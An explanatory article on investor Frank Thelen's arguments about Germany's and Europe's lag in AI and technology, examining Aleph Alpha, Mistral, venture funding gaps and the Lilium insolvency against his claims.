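# Frank Thelen on Europe's and Germany's competitiveness and sovereignty in AI

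## Frank Thelen's career and his view of German technology up to 2022

Frank Thelen, born in Bonn in 1975, is a German founder, technology investor and author. He argues that Germany and the rest of Europe are falling behind the United States and China in the technologies that matter most for their economies, including artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks this is because Europeans regulate too much, invest too little and avoid risk. A businessman rather than a researcher, he says he reached the core of this view in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

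Most Germans know Thelen from "Die Höhle der Löwen", the German version of the investment show "Shark Tank". He joined its panel in 2014, and the show had 3.3 million viewers by its third season. Talk shows regularly invite him to explain technology, and from 2018 to 2021 he and Dorothee Bär, the minister of state responsible for digital policy, jointly chaired the Innovation Council, which advised the German government on digitalisation. His press biography, Frank Thelen Media's *VITA* (2025), lists nearly 500,000 followers on LinkedIn and another 500,000 on other platforms. He both popularises technology and invests in it, which is relevant when assessing his forecasts.

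### The companies

Thelen started his first company at 18 to make software for producing multimedia CD-ROMs. twisd grew out of that company and built a router on the free operating system Linux. The router connected an office network to the internet, and customers could manage it through a web page. According to the biography on Thelen's website, *Hey 👋 it’s me, Frank*, twisd received 1.4 million deutschmarks in 1997 from venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in return for shares. The company prepared a stock-market listing in 1999, then went bankrupt when the dotcom bubble burst. Thelen had personally guaranteed a million marks of debt, according to *Frank Thelen talks about leadership in times of digitalization* (2019), Greator's announcement of one of his speeches. He was broke at 25, according to a review of his autobiography by Basic Thinking (2018).

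He has warned founders against private debt ever since. "Rather live on cornflakes and move back in with your parents," he advises in *Frank Thelen* (Schlangenotto, 2022), a profile for his speakers' agency. He also wants Germans to take more risk. The two positions are compatible because investors can spread their losses over many companies, while a founder who is personally liable for the debts cannot.

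His next company, ip.labs, let photo shops take orders for prints, cards and photo books over the internet. Thelen dates it to 2004 and writes that it soon earned more cash than it spent, never needed outside investors and led the world market after five years, with more than 100 million users. *Founded in 2004*, ip labs' own company history, uses nearly the same wording. Five years from 2004 would be 2009, but the Japanese group Fujifilm bought the firm in January 2008. In its press release on the purchase, Fujifilm (2008) traced the firm's photo systems back to 1997 and described them as prominent in many photo labs and chain stores, but did not mention a world lead. The sale was still an exit, meaning a sale or listing through which a start-up's owners get their money out. Estimates of the price run from 13 to 19 million euros.

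The failure of doo is better documented. Thelen founded it in June 2011 with Marc Sieberger and Alex Koch, and raised 10 million dollars for apps that gathered all of a user's documents in one searchable place. Tech.eu's *Document app Doo goes the way of the dodo* (2014) reported that the company had just over 200,000 users in October 2013, far below its goals, and switched off its servers in March 2014. In its farewell post, the team admitted that either its assumptions had been wrong or its product had not solved the problem.

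Thelen gave a kinder explanation in Tech.eu's *German startup Doo rebuffed acquisition interest from Dropbox prior to product shutdown* (2014). He said that the technology was good and doo had 300,000 users, but engagement was low and the market was still a few years away. Sources told Tech.eu that Dropbox had wanted to buy the company. Thelen would not confirm that, but said he preferred building something new to moving his team to Silicon Valley to "work as code monkeys". The new product was a scanning app, Scanbot. Thelen's website now describes doo as "one of the first AI-centered document management systems". Neither press report from 2014 uses that label, though it may well fit software that sorts documents by content.

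Doo's main product failed because too few people wanted it, not because of regulation or a shortage of money. When the company gave the product up, it could still pay some 30 people for at least another year. Thelen's general explanation of why European technology companies stay small hardly covers this kind of failure.

Since 2017 the same three founders have run Freigeist Capital, the successor to Thelen's earlier investment firm e42. Freigeist backs early-stage start-ups, including the air-taxi maker Lilium and the business-software company Xentral. In 2021 Thelen started a company that manages funds of listed technology shares and named it after his second book.

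### Tenfold improvement

"Startup-DNA" (2018) is Thelen's autobiography and describes his bankruptcy and recovery. His argument about Europe appears in his second book, *10xDNA* (Thelen, 2020), where he recalls that it began while he was writing the first. In late 2017 he meant only to explain a few new technologies, but he concluded that if his description was right, Europe would become a mere supplier of data for the United States and China. He writes that Europe had already "lost" the internet and the cloud and had produced no important technology company since SAP, the German maker of business software. As evidence that the damage was spreading, he cites Tesla, which overtook Germany's largest carmaker in market value in January 2020 and a month later was worth more than VW and BMW together. He concludes that Germany's most important industry had lost to a newcomer, but share prices are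 weak evidence for this because they reflect what investors expect, not how many cars a company sells.

"10x" means making something ten times better instead of a few percent better. Thelen traces the idea to the moon landing, quoting the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as saying that rockets had to become ten times as powerful for it. He argues that engineers from that project carried the attitude into Silicon Valley companies. Most chief executives are content with improvements of 2 to 3 percent a year. Thelen writes that for Google co-founder Larry Page, even a 10 percent improvement means doing the same thing as before. A team with a tenfold target can't just polish the existing product and has to start again from what physics and chemistry allow.

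His best example is Gmail, which in 2004 offered every user a gigabyte of storage, 250 times what Yahoo gave, when a gigabyte cost about 4 dollars. At that price, storage for 300 million users would have cost 1.2 billion dollars. Thelen writes that no German financial controller would have allowed it, but the Gmail team expected the price of storage to collapse, and it fell to a few cents per gigabyte.

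The arithmetic shows why the team's assumption mattered so much. Suppose that the amount of storage a dollar buys grows either by 10 percent a year or by doubling every two years:

| Years from the start | Price of a gigabyte, 10 percent a year | Price of a gigabyte, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $3.31 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $2.73 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $1.54 | $0.13 |
| 20 | $0.59 | $0.004 |

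After ten years, the same 300 million gigabytes cost about 460 million dollars with improvement of 10 percent a year and under 40 million with doubling every two years. A tenfold improvement takes 24 years at 10 percent a year, roughly 80 to 115 years at the 2 to 3 percent that Thelen attributes to most chief executives, and less than seven years with doubling every two years. The gap is modest at first, so he wants companies to plan in decades and ignore quarterly figures.

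A doubling rate describes past progress, which continues only as long as engineers keep finding the next step. Batteries, drug trials and aircraft certification have never improved at the pace at which computer storage has become cheaper. A technology that works can still fail because it costs too much. Thelen himself mentions Foghorn, a project at Google's research company X to make fuel from seawater. The method worked, but X dropped it because large-scale production would not have been profitable. Demand can also be too weak, as it was at doo. The famous successes are a small share of what was tried. By Thelen's account, X looks at about a hundred ideas a year and pursues a handful. The book is also careless with large numbers. It puts the outside capital raised by Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, at over three trillion dollars ("drei Billionen"), presumably a mistranslation of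 three billion.

Thelen expects the effect to be larger this time because several technologies are arriving at once. He calls them a construction kit: AI, robots, blockchain, fast mobile networks with connected devices, 3D printing, synthetic biology and new forms of energy. All depend on digital technology, and each can serve as a part for the others. His best examples are from China. Once nearly everyone there had the app WeChat and paid with it, a founder could start a bike-sharing or group-buying service without first having to find customers or build a payment system. The data from those payments and journeys could then train AI. The argument is plausible for technologies that support one another, as phones, payments and data did, but it is weaker as a forecast that everything in the kit will mature together, because a product that needs four new technologies has to wait for the slowest.

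### "We completely slept through digitalisation"

"Wir haben die Digitalisierung komplett verpennt" is the title of an interview Thelen gave on the Pioneer One, the ship in Berlin from which the media company The Pioneer works. His agency's page, Premium Speakers' *Frank Thelen*, lists the interview without a date, but it cannot predate 2020, when the ship went into service.

He set out the complaint in more detail during the pandemic in *We desperately need a new mindset*, an interview with ELO, which sells document-management software and so has its own interest in digitalization. Germany "never really took digitalization seriously", he said. Public health offices still worked mainly on paper, which he believed had led to many deaths, though he gave no figure. He said managers thought about avoiding mistakes and collecting their next annual bonus. He thought Germany should spend far more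 on research, change its laws faster when a new technology appears, and become world market leader in at least one field of the coming wave of technology. His model was France, where President Macron was willing to invest in start-ups.

His harshest criticism was of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He told ELO that it made the use of data "virtually impossible" for German companies, while big American companies were exempt. American companies are not exempt, because the law applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. It would have been a stronger argument that large corporations can more easily afford to comply than start-ups can.

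Others shared most of Thelen's diagnosis. In the Bundesregierung's *Podcast vom 23.06.2018* (2018), Chancellor Angela Merkel, asked whether Germany had missed its chance, granted that many digital companies came from Asia or the United States and said that the country had to make an effort. That October, Mahler (2018), in a long Der Spiegel article titled *Die Reifeprüfung*, judged Germany badly prepared for an economy in which software matters more than engineering. A year later, Thelen's essay on start-ups appeared in a collection by European business leaders, Baumann, Sewing and colleagues (2019), alongside chapters by the heads of Bayer and Deutsche Bank. Thelen brought the diagnosis to a large audience in simple language.

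### Digital sovereignty and European champions

Digital sovereignty, a term that recurs in the later debate, is the ability of a state or region to run its essential digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers who could cut it off or set its terms. For example, a ministry might keep all its files in an American company's cloud. If the company doubles its price, or Washington orders it to stop the service, the ministry needs to move its files elsewhere. It keeps most of its sovereignty, even while buying abroad, if it can do so within weeks rather than years.

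In September 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, voiced the same worry in an interview by Peters (2026), *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig*. He said he was shocked that the country was waking up only now, and blamed decades of political neglect for its dependence on American technology companies. Thelen describes the same dependence in the foreword to his 2020 book, where he portrays Europe as a supplier of data, though he does not use the term.

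A European champion is a European company large enough to compete with the leading American and Chinese firms in its field. Bublitz, Leisinger and Yang, three economists at the German finance ministry, noted in 2019 that calls for such companies were growing, but they preferred a broad policy to make the whole single market more competitive. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since said that Europe needs "Global Champions" rather than European ones, and called the EU's merger rules outdated (*Federal Chancellor Friedrich Merz at the European Industry Summit*, 2026). Mergers are one way to create large companies, but Thelen puts his hopes in start-ups that grow. A draft of his new website carries the slogan *Building and backing Europe's technology champions*.

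Competitiveness in AI does not guarantee sovereignty, though people often use the terms as if one led to the other. A European champion that trained its AI on American chips in an American data centre would compete well and still depend on foreign suppliers.

### What he already argued before ChatGPT

Thelen had made most of his later case about AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had already criticised the lag behind the United States and China, the braking effect of data protection, managers' fear of mistakes and the lack of money for research. The 2020 book also reports China's goal of becoming the world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and quotes without comment a forecast by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that China would be ahead by 2025. Thelen repeated the same diagnosis some years later, when he warned a Zurich audience about Europe's technological lag.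 He also went well beyond it in that talk, predicting that humanoid robots will become the world's biggest product, according to the summary on his *Press & articles* page.

The weight Thelen gives to AI has changed. In the 2021 paperback, the chapter on AI is the longest on a single technology, at 20 pages, but mobile networks and connected devices get 18 and blockchain 16. The foreword is milder about regulation than his later complaints. He wanted Europe to be strong enough to have a say in "whether and how" the world regulates AI, because he did not trust the United States and China to find the right answers alone.

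Thelen's view of how much capital innovation requires is now out of date. He told ELO that "unlimited computing capacity" now let anyone develop innovations, even without large amounts of seed capital. That was a fair description of making an app in 2020, but training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) takes specialised chips and capital on a scale that very few European companies have been able to raise.

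## European AI labs since 2023, with Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Six months after the release of ChatGPT, Thelen spoke at OMR, a large digital-marketing conference in Hamburg where AI was the main topic that year. Weinand (2023) summarised the talk for Thelen's speakers' agency in *Frank Thelen at OMR in Hamburg on the future of technology*. Thelen told the audience that people would lose their jobs to others who knew how to use AI, rather than to AI itself. He said Germany had to invest in education and research and make it easier to found and expand technology companies if it wanted to keep up with international competition. His advice was much the same as in 2020, although ChatGPT had made the subject more urgent.

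He was more specific in November 2023 on *FYI - For Your Innovation*, the podcast of the American fund company ARK Invest. According to the show notes for the episode, *Disruptive Innovation in Europe with Frank Thelen*, he said that Germany had potential in very young technology companies but stifled it through a lack of late-stage capital, the large investments that let an established start-up expand. He also thought that Europe needed star entrepreneurs to inspire others, and that it might lead in robotics and biotechnology because it is good at manufacturing. He warned that Germany might lose its car industry "very fast and very soon", pointing to Tesla, in which he and his hosts had invested.

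Neither summary includes Thelen's opinion of the German company Aleph Alpha or the French company Mistral. The two were then Europe's main hopes for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. According to the encyclopedia article *Aleph Alpha*, the company raised 5.3 million euros in 2020 and another 23 million in 2021, and sold only to businesses and public authorities. Its selling point was a language model, Luminous, that could show which sources it had used for an answer.

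In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced the deal that made it famous. One of the investors, the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, described it as a funding round "totaling more than $500 million" (Hotard (2023), in *Sovereign and trustworthy AI*). German newspapers later reported that only about 110 million euros of this was for shares in the company. Around 300 million was research funding from the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, the owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and the rest was mostly promised orders.

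The difference matters because a lab can spend equity on whatever it needs most, including chips and data centres for training. Research grants are usually tied to a specific purpose, and orders bring in money only after the company delivers something. Aleph Alpha was delivering little at the time, with revenue of roughly a million euros in 2023 and a loss many times larger.

As late as September 2024, *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) presented Aleph Alpha as Europe's best chance of advancing AI outside Silicon Valley. That same month, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models. Andrulis had concluded that a European language model was not a business in itself. The company turned to smaller models for particular tasks and to software that helps authorities and manufacturers use AI models from any developer.

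Andrulis later had to step down as chief executive. By January 2026, Aleph Alpha's *About Us* page no longer listed him on the executive team, and Reto Spörri was co-chief executive. Three months later, the Canadian company Cohere, also founded in 2019, announced that it would take over Aleph Alpha, which The Decoder described as "once hailed as Germany's answer to OpenAI".

The deal had the terms of a takeover, although both companies presented it as a merger. Cohere's shareholders were to receive around 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10 percent, as Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters. At the valuation of roughly 20 billion dollars that The Decoder gave, Aleph Alpha's share would be worth about 2 billion. That is a good return on the equity investors had put in, but only on paper until they can sell their shares. The Schwarz Group, already a major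 shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed 500 million euros, or about 600 million dollars, in what Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls "structured financing".

The companies signed the final agreement in September 2026, subject to regulators' approval. Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with more than 1,000 employees in total, and to keep Heidelberg as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's chief executives, is to become chief operating officer.

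Cohere then raised far more money than Aleph Alpha ever had. In October it completed the first part of a round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (about 4.7 billion euros), at a valuation of about 23.9 billion euros. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) puts Schwarz's commitment at 600 million US dollars and the Canadian government's at up to 1.14 billion. The billions in the headline of Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) are the size of the whole round, not Schwarz's share. In connection with the round, Cohere will spend about 1.2 billion dollars on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said that its headquarters would stay there.

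Wildberger, the German digital minister, had welcomed the merger as creating a global AI champion. It may become one, but it would be hard to call it a European champion, because the company that decides what to build next is mostly under Canadian control. The researchers stay in Heidelberg, and Schwarz gets a model for its cloud service STACKIT.

Aleph Alpha has continued to make models. On 3 October 2026, the company, which had about 200 employees, released Kolibri, a German and English model for public administration and industry. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) quotes Scheer as saying that Kolibri proves Germany has the talent to develop competitive AI models. Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026) reports that the company trained the model from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland.

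Kolibri's design shows that a smaller lab can try to compete by reducing the computation its model needs. The model has 78.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 3.46 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word (TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026)). In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small selector chooses which of the network's many specialised parts handle each token. Each token therefore needs less than 5 percent of the calculation that a conventional model of the same size would need. The customer still has to keep all the parameters in memory, but at one byte each they take up about 78 gigabytes, which a single well-equipped server can hold.

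Kolibri is also an open-weight model, meaning that Aleph Alpha has published its trained parameters, so a ministry can run it on its own machines and keep doing so if the company changes owner or stops supporting it. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) notes that the model is not the best open-weight model for reasoning, and lists its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency as the arguments in its favour. These are good reasons for a German authority to buy it, but they would matter much less to a customer in Brazil. This limits how large a company can grow by selling such models.

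### Mistral

Mistral started four years after Aleph Alpha and overtook it within a year. Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, left Google DeepMind and Meta to found it in Paris in the spring of 2023. Investors gave them 105 million euros a few weeks later, before they had a product.

| Date | Aleph Alpha | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | €28.3 million in two rounds | not yet founded |
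| June 2023 | | €105 million |
| November and December 2023 | over $500 million announced, about €110 million of it equity | €385 million, valuation about €1.8 billion |
| June 2024 | | €600 million, valuation about €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | | €1.7 billion, valuation €11.7 billion |
| April 2026 | takeover by Cohere announced | |
| September 2026 | final agreement with Cohere | €3 billion, valuation over €21 billion |

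Mistral's early strategy was to give its models away. Programmers can test an open-weight model, adapt it and build it into their products, so a small company can become known without a sales force. Mistral earns its money from customers who want larger models, adaptation to their own data, or someone to run the whole system for them. In May 2024, Der Spiegel (2024) pointed out that almost all of Mistral's American competitors charge for access and keep their parameters secret. Experts quoted in the magazine already saw Mistral overtaking Aleph Alpha.

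The same article asked whether Mistral, Europe's supposed saviour, was a traitor. In February 2024 Mistral had agreed to sell its models through Microsoft and had let Microsoft take a small stake, worth about 15 million euros. The deal gave Mistral, which had few salespeople, access to Microsoft's customers. But customers who bought the models this way ran them in an American cloud, which gave them little of the independence that European politicians wanted from Mistral.

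By January 2025 Mistral had no serious European competitor left. A year earlier, several start-ups could plausibly have challenged OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), but the well-funded ones in Germany and Britain had since faltered or stopped making major models. That September ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are used to make the most advanced chips, led Mistral's next funding round, investing 1.3 billion euros. In the Centre for European Reform's *Mistral emerges as last, best hope for European AI contender* (2025), the economist Sander Tordoir called the investment "a bet on the future of a sovereign tech ecosystem".

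Mistral's €3bn funding round in September 2026 was the largest equity round that any European technology company had raised. South Korea's Samsung and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund led it together (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral announced the round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, a title that states its ambition. The company now also rents out computing capacity and sells tools that customers use to train their own models.

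### The gap to the leaders, and what explains it

Mistral has not reached that frontier. Its newest general models in September 2026 were Medium 3.5 and Small 4. American companies make the most capable models and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, so Mistral is behind in both groups, even though it chose to specialise in open-weight models. Its valuation is a European record but still trails those of its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). The EU's AI envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, 2026, *EU-KI-Gesandter*).

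This supports Thelen's general claim that Europe is behind. The evidence is more mixed for his explanations, which are too much regulation, too little investment and too little appetite for risk.

Money explains much of why Aleph Alpha fell behind Mistral. When Aleph Alpha stopped competing in September 2024, it had raised about 140 million euros in equity, while Mistral had raised almost 1.1 billion. With so much less to spend on computing, Aleph Alpha could hardly have kept up. The sources of the later funding also fit what Thelen said in 2023. A South Korean company and a public fund led Mistral's largest round, and Aleph Alpha found its large investors by joining Cohere, a Canadian company. But two European companies, ASML and Schwarz, also had hundreds of millions to invest. Schwarz put its money into Cohere, so part of the problem was a lack of European companies that Schwarz considered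 worth backing on that scale.

Regulation can't explain why one company did so much better than the other, because Paris and Heidelberg are subject to the same AI Act and privacy law. European rules might still hold both companies back against American competitors, but comparing the two can't settle that. In Aleph Alpha's market, strict rules even help sell the product. Kumar, an IBM engineer who lives in Germany, recalls Americans telling him that Europeans regulate and don't innovate. He sees Kolibri as an answer to them because its makers designed it with the AI Act in mind. He has a fair point about Kolibri, but one product is little evidence of whether the same rules prevented others in Europe.

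The two companies differ most in risk-taking. Mistral's first investors put 105 million euros into three researchers and a plan. Aleph Alpha's backers tied most of their money to research and orders, which protected them if the company failed but also made it more likely to fail against better-funded rivals. Thelen could fairly cite this as an example of German caution. He would also have to add that some of Mistral's first investors were European, and that the company developed in France, whose start-up policy he had praised in 2020.

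None of the three explanations fits Aleph Alpha's weak sales. The company started early and had good access to ministries and large manufacturers, but its customers paid it only about a million euros in 2023. Like Thelen's document app doo, it had a product that too few people were ready to buy.

### Whether Europe should build champions

People who want a European AI champion usually begin with Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Mensch writes on Mistral AI's website for its European campaign that this dependence leaves Europe with less influence, less control over its future and greater exposure to digital threats. He has a financial interest, since his company would receive much of the money, but others share the concern. When Canada invested in Cohere, Carney complained that very few companies in very few countries hold the most powerful AI systems. Fortune (2026) described the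 deal as part of a wider search by countries such as Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. In November 2026 founders and researchers warned the EU that Europe must not sleep through the AI revolution (Euronews' *Tech-Gründer und Forscher warnen EU* (2026)), nearly the same words that Thelen had used about digitalisation.

Another argument for training large models locally is that it gives a region people who know how to do it. Some of them leave to found other companies, as Mistral's founders left Google and Meta. A region that only buys models has fewer such people, so it can't quickly start making its own if its suppliers raise prices or withdraw.

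Opponents reply that a model slightly worse than the best is a poor product, because customers can switch to a better one within days. A champion would have to match its rivals' spending every year just to keep up. The opponents would rather spend the money on applications and specialised models, where Europe has industrial data and some strong companies that did not first have to build the leading large language model. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators that compete with the best in the world, Celonis in Munich analyses business processes, and Helsing builds AI for defence.

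In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model trained with far fewer resources than its American competitors used. Supporters of champions can cite it as proof that a latecomer can catch up without the largest budget. Opponents can answer that anyone in Europe was free to download the model, which made it less necessary to build one at home. A downloaded model can't be taken back, so its users are protected against a sudden cut-off. But they have no claim to the next version, and AI advances so fast that an old model soon loses much of its value.

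The dispute therefore depends largely on two predictions: whether foreign companies will keep selling Europeans their best models, and how much worse a European substitute would be if they stopped. Applications are the better investment if access is secure, but if it is not, even a second-rate European model is worth a lot as a backup. That model would also need a secure supply of hardware, and Gerut (2026) noted in *‘Getting control where we can’* that most of the chips for Europe's sovereign AI still come from the United States.

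Europe's publicly planned champions have done poorly in software. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a search engine meant to rival Google. The partners disagreed about what it should be, Germany left within two years to run its own research programme, Theseus, and neither produced a competitor to Google. Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud project from 2019, ended up mainly writing common standards while American companies kept most of the market. Supporters of champions prefer to cite Airbus, which needed decades of public support before it matched Boeing. Airbus is a less encouraging example for AI, because a language model stays on sale for perhaps a year, compared with decades for an aircraft.

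### The programmes now under way

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, plans to help create three European frontier labs to avoid backing only one company. It usually runs such programmes as contests, funding several teams and dropping the weaker ones at each stage, which suits a field where nobody knows which technical approach will win. The final stage would be hard to fund. Mistral has raised about 5.8 billion euros since 2023 and is still behind, so three labs on the same scale would need more than 17 billion. An agency can pay for the early experiments, but private investors would have to provide most of the money.

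Research institutes are attempting a smaller project. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told DW it was about to sign an agreement with its French partner, Inria, for a joint AI centre with offices in both countries.

Investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative have promised much larger sums. The American investment firm General Catalyst organised the initiative, and more than 60 European companies, including Mistral, had joined by its launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The investors said they had set aside 150 billion euros for AI in Europe over five years, fifty times the size of Mistral's latest funding round. Each investor decides where its own money goes rather than paying into a shared fund, and some of the money would probably have gone into European companies anyway. The pledge's effect is therefore hard to measure, because a large investment in a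 European lab may count towards the 150 billion without the pledge having caused it.

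## Capital and risk-taking in Germany, 2024 to 2026

Thelen's argument concerns both fear of failure and the lack of late-stage capital, which he complained of in 2023. By then he had named remedies such as more money for research and a state as willing as France's to invest in start-ups, but these do not settle who should provide the hundreds of millions that a growing technology company may need.

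### From the first round to the exit

A start-up usually finances itself by selling new shares in a series of rounds. In the first, the founders give up part of the company for a few hundred thousand or a few million euros and build a product. Thelen's firm Freigeist invests at this stage. Its investment of just over a million euros in the Bulgarian satellite maker EnduroSat was its largest single investment up to then, according to the *News* list on his website. Breakout rounds, which the data company Dealroom usually counts from 15 to 100 million dollars, pay for staff and new markets once the product sells. Late-stage rounds are larger still and pay for factories or, in AI, computing power. The exit then repays the investors.

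Early investors need later funding rounds because most of their companies fail. *Making Fun of Fundamental investors* (2021), a post on the investment blog Value and Opportunity, estimates that of a venture fund's ten investments, six or seven lose money, one or two do all right, and one has to make up for the rest. If a fund puts a million euros into each of ten companies, and seven return nothing and two return only their million, the tenth has to bring in 28 million for the fund to triple its money. A company rarely becomes that valuable unless someone pays for its expansion.

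European AI companies run short of money as they grow, according to a March 2026 report by Dealroom and the technology investor Prosus. In *The State of AI in Europe*, a summary of the report, Kostov (2026) writes that Europe matches the United States in early-stage funding, but that American investors outspend Europe three to one at the breakout stage and nine to one at the late stage. More than half of the growth funding for Europe's best AI companies is foreign. Investment in European AI still reached a record 21.8 billion dollars in 2025, up 58 percent from about 13.8 billion the year before.

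These figures fit what Thelen said in 2023 very well, but they do not prove that a lack of money is the cause, because investors also invest less where they find fewer companies worth backing. Daniel Wiegand, the founder of the aircraft maker Lilium, told Deutsche Bank that Europe was a good place to raise up to 100 million euros, but that investors were hard to find for anything between 100 million and a billion.

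Dealroom and Prosus want pension funds to fill the gap. According to Kostov's summary, European pension funds hold 13 trillion euros, and raising their venture allocation to 3 percent would release 100 billion "overnight". These figures are hard to reconcile, because 3 percent of 13 trillion is 390 billion, so the increase would be 100 billion only if the funds already had about 2.2 percent in venture capital. Even 100 billion is roughly five times what investors put into European AI in 2025. Venture funds could not invest that much sensibly in a short time, and too much money for too few companies would mostly raise those companies' share prices.

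Germany's venture market is small, though the state is already active in it. KfW Capital, the venture arm of the state development bank KfW, has 130 venture funds in its portfolio. In an interview in Börsianer Grün's *ESG bleibt ein Gewinn*, KfW Capital said that AI start-ups raised around 1.8 billion euros on the German venture market in 2024. Mistral raised nearly as much in one round in September 2025.

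The complaint about caution also has support, at least for large companies. *Deutschland in der Innovationsfalle* (Jahn and Schimroszik, 2024) reports on a study by researchers and entrepreneurs who see the German economy in a "mid-tech trap", in which companies spend too much of their research money on technologies with little room left to grow.

### Lilium

Wiegand and three other graduates of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) founded Lilium in 2015 to build an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Thelen was among the first investors, along with Skype's co-founder Niklas Zennström and the Chinese company Tencent. TUM reported in an early profile of Wiegand that Lilium had raised 100 million euros in equity. Thelen recalls in a post on his LinkedIn page, *Innovation is the core of my DNA*, that the team threw together its first business plan shortly before meeting him, which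 he says "is exactly what convinced me!"

Lilium did get past the 100-million mark. It raised 240 million dollars in one round and another 35 million soon afterwards, which lifted its valuation above a billion (TUM's *Valuation of start-up Lilium tops $1 billion*). In 2021 it listed on the Nasdaq in New York by merging with a shell company that had raised money in advance to buy a business. Basic Thinking (2025) reported that by mid-2024 Lilium had lost almost 1.5 billion euros with hardly any revenue. Some of that will be accounting items that used no cash, but Lilium had clearly used up far more than the 140 million or so of equity that Aleph Alpha raised. Much of the money came from outside Europe, which supports Thelen's point about where growth capital is, but it is harder to argue that Lilium never got any.

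In 2024 the company asked for a state guarantee, a government's promise to repay a loan if the borrower cannot. KfW was to lend 100 million euros, with the federal government and Bavaria each covering half of the risk, which is why press reports mention both 50 and 100 million. The lender could convert the loan into shares. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's cabinet and the state parliament's budget committee agreed, on the strict condition that the federal government took on the same amount.

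The federal government decided not to support Lilium. Transport minister Volker Wissing had urged members of parliament to approve the guarantee quickly, but several members of the governing parties objected (Eulerpool, citing Der Spiegel). The most prominent was Frank Schäffler, who handled the matter for Wissing's own party, the liberal FDP. He opposed helping the company because the financial risk was so high (EVMagz). On 17 October Bavaria's economy minister, Hubert Aiwanger, accused the federal government of going back on its word, though he acknowledged that there were arguments for and against the aid (Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Staatsminister kommentiert die Entscheidung der Bundesregierung, Lilium nicht zu unterstützen* (2024)).

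A week later Lilium (2024) announced that its two main German subsidiaries would file for insolvency. Private investors had promised money only if the KfW loan came through, so the company lost both. It had also been negotiating a French guarantee for a 219-million-euro loan to build a battery factory and an assembly line in south-western France.

More than 650 founders and investors had signed an appeal for the guarantee. In Sifted's *German startup founders and investors call on federal government* (2024), the German Startup Association warned that Germany's reputation as a place for research-heavy companies would suffer lasting damage. Lilium's chief executive, Klaus Roewe, said this was not a rescue of a failing company, because the loan was fully repayable. Lilium also said its rivals were getting grants and loans in the United States, France, China, Brazil and Britain.

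A loan is "repayable" only if the borrower survives. If the chance of survival is one in two and a failure leaves nothing, a lender of 100 million has to get back 200 million from a surviving borrower to break even on average. Interest could not provide that much, but converting the loan into shares could if the shares became very valuable. Basic Thinking (2024) welcomed the refusal in a commentary titled "no speculation with taxpayers' money" and argued that Lilium's problems went deeper than the missing aid.

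The critics had good technical reasons for caution. After nine years, the aircraft that Lilium meant to sell had not flown. The company had originally aimed to carry passengers in 2025, but now planned the first flight for early that year and expected deliveries in 2026. Certification was repeatedly delayed, and Lilium could not earn revenue without it. The design also needed a lot of power to hover, which is a heavy burden for a battery-powered aircraft. Small propellers have to push air down much faster than a helicopter's rotor does to lift the same weight, and in the ideal case, reducing the propeller area to a quarter doubles the power needed to hover.

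The loan would not have paid for the rest of the work either. It came to about 7 percent of Lilium's losses so far, and the company's plan relied on new investment and customers' advance payments after the first flight. Its pipeline of more than 780 aircraft included reservations, options and memoranda of understanding as well as firm orders.

Investors bought Lilium's business on 24 December 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), but it was insolvent again by early March. A motion in the Bayerischer Landtag then asked for help for employees in financial need, including foreign specialists worried about their right to stay. Munich Startup has since added a caption to Doll's *Lilium files for insolvency* (2024) that reads, "After the sale of the patents, nothing is left of Lilium." The second failure makes it more likely that the budget committee saved taxpayers a loss, but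 does not prove it, because a company is harder to finance after an insolvency. Investors have not given up on the industry. By July 2026, the share price of one of Lilium's competitors had risen clearly since Lilium's collapse (onvista's *Was Flugtaxi-Aktien inzwischen taugen*, 2026).

It is doubtful that the refusal was typically German. Volocopter, another German air-taxi maker, had also failed to get guarantees from Berlin and two states, but Sifted noted that Sweden's government had likewise ruled out help for the battery maker Northvolt. TUM came closest to Thelen's general argument in a statement that expressed dismay at Germany's lack of a culture of innovation and blamed petty objections for holding back great ideas. The university had an obvious attachment to the company, which its graduates had founded.

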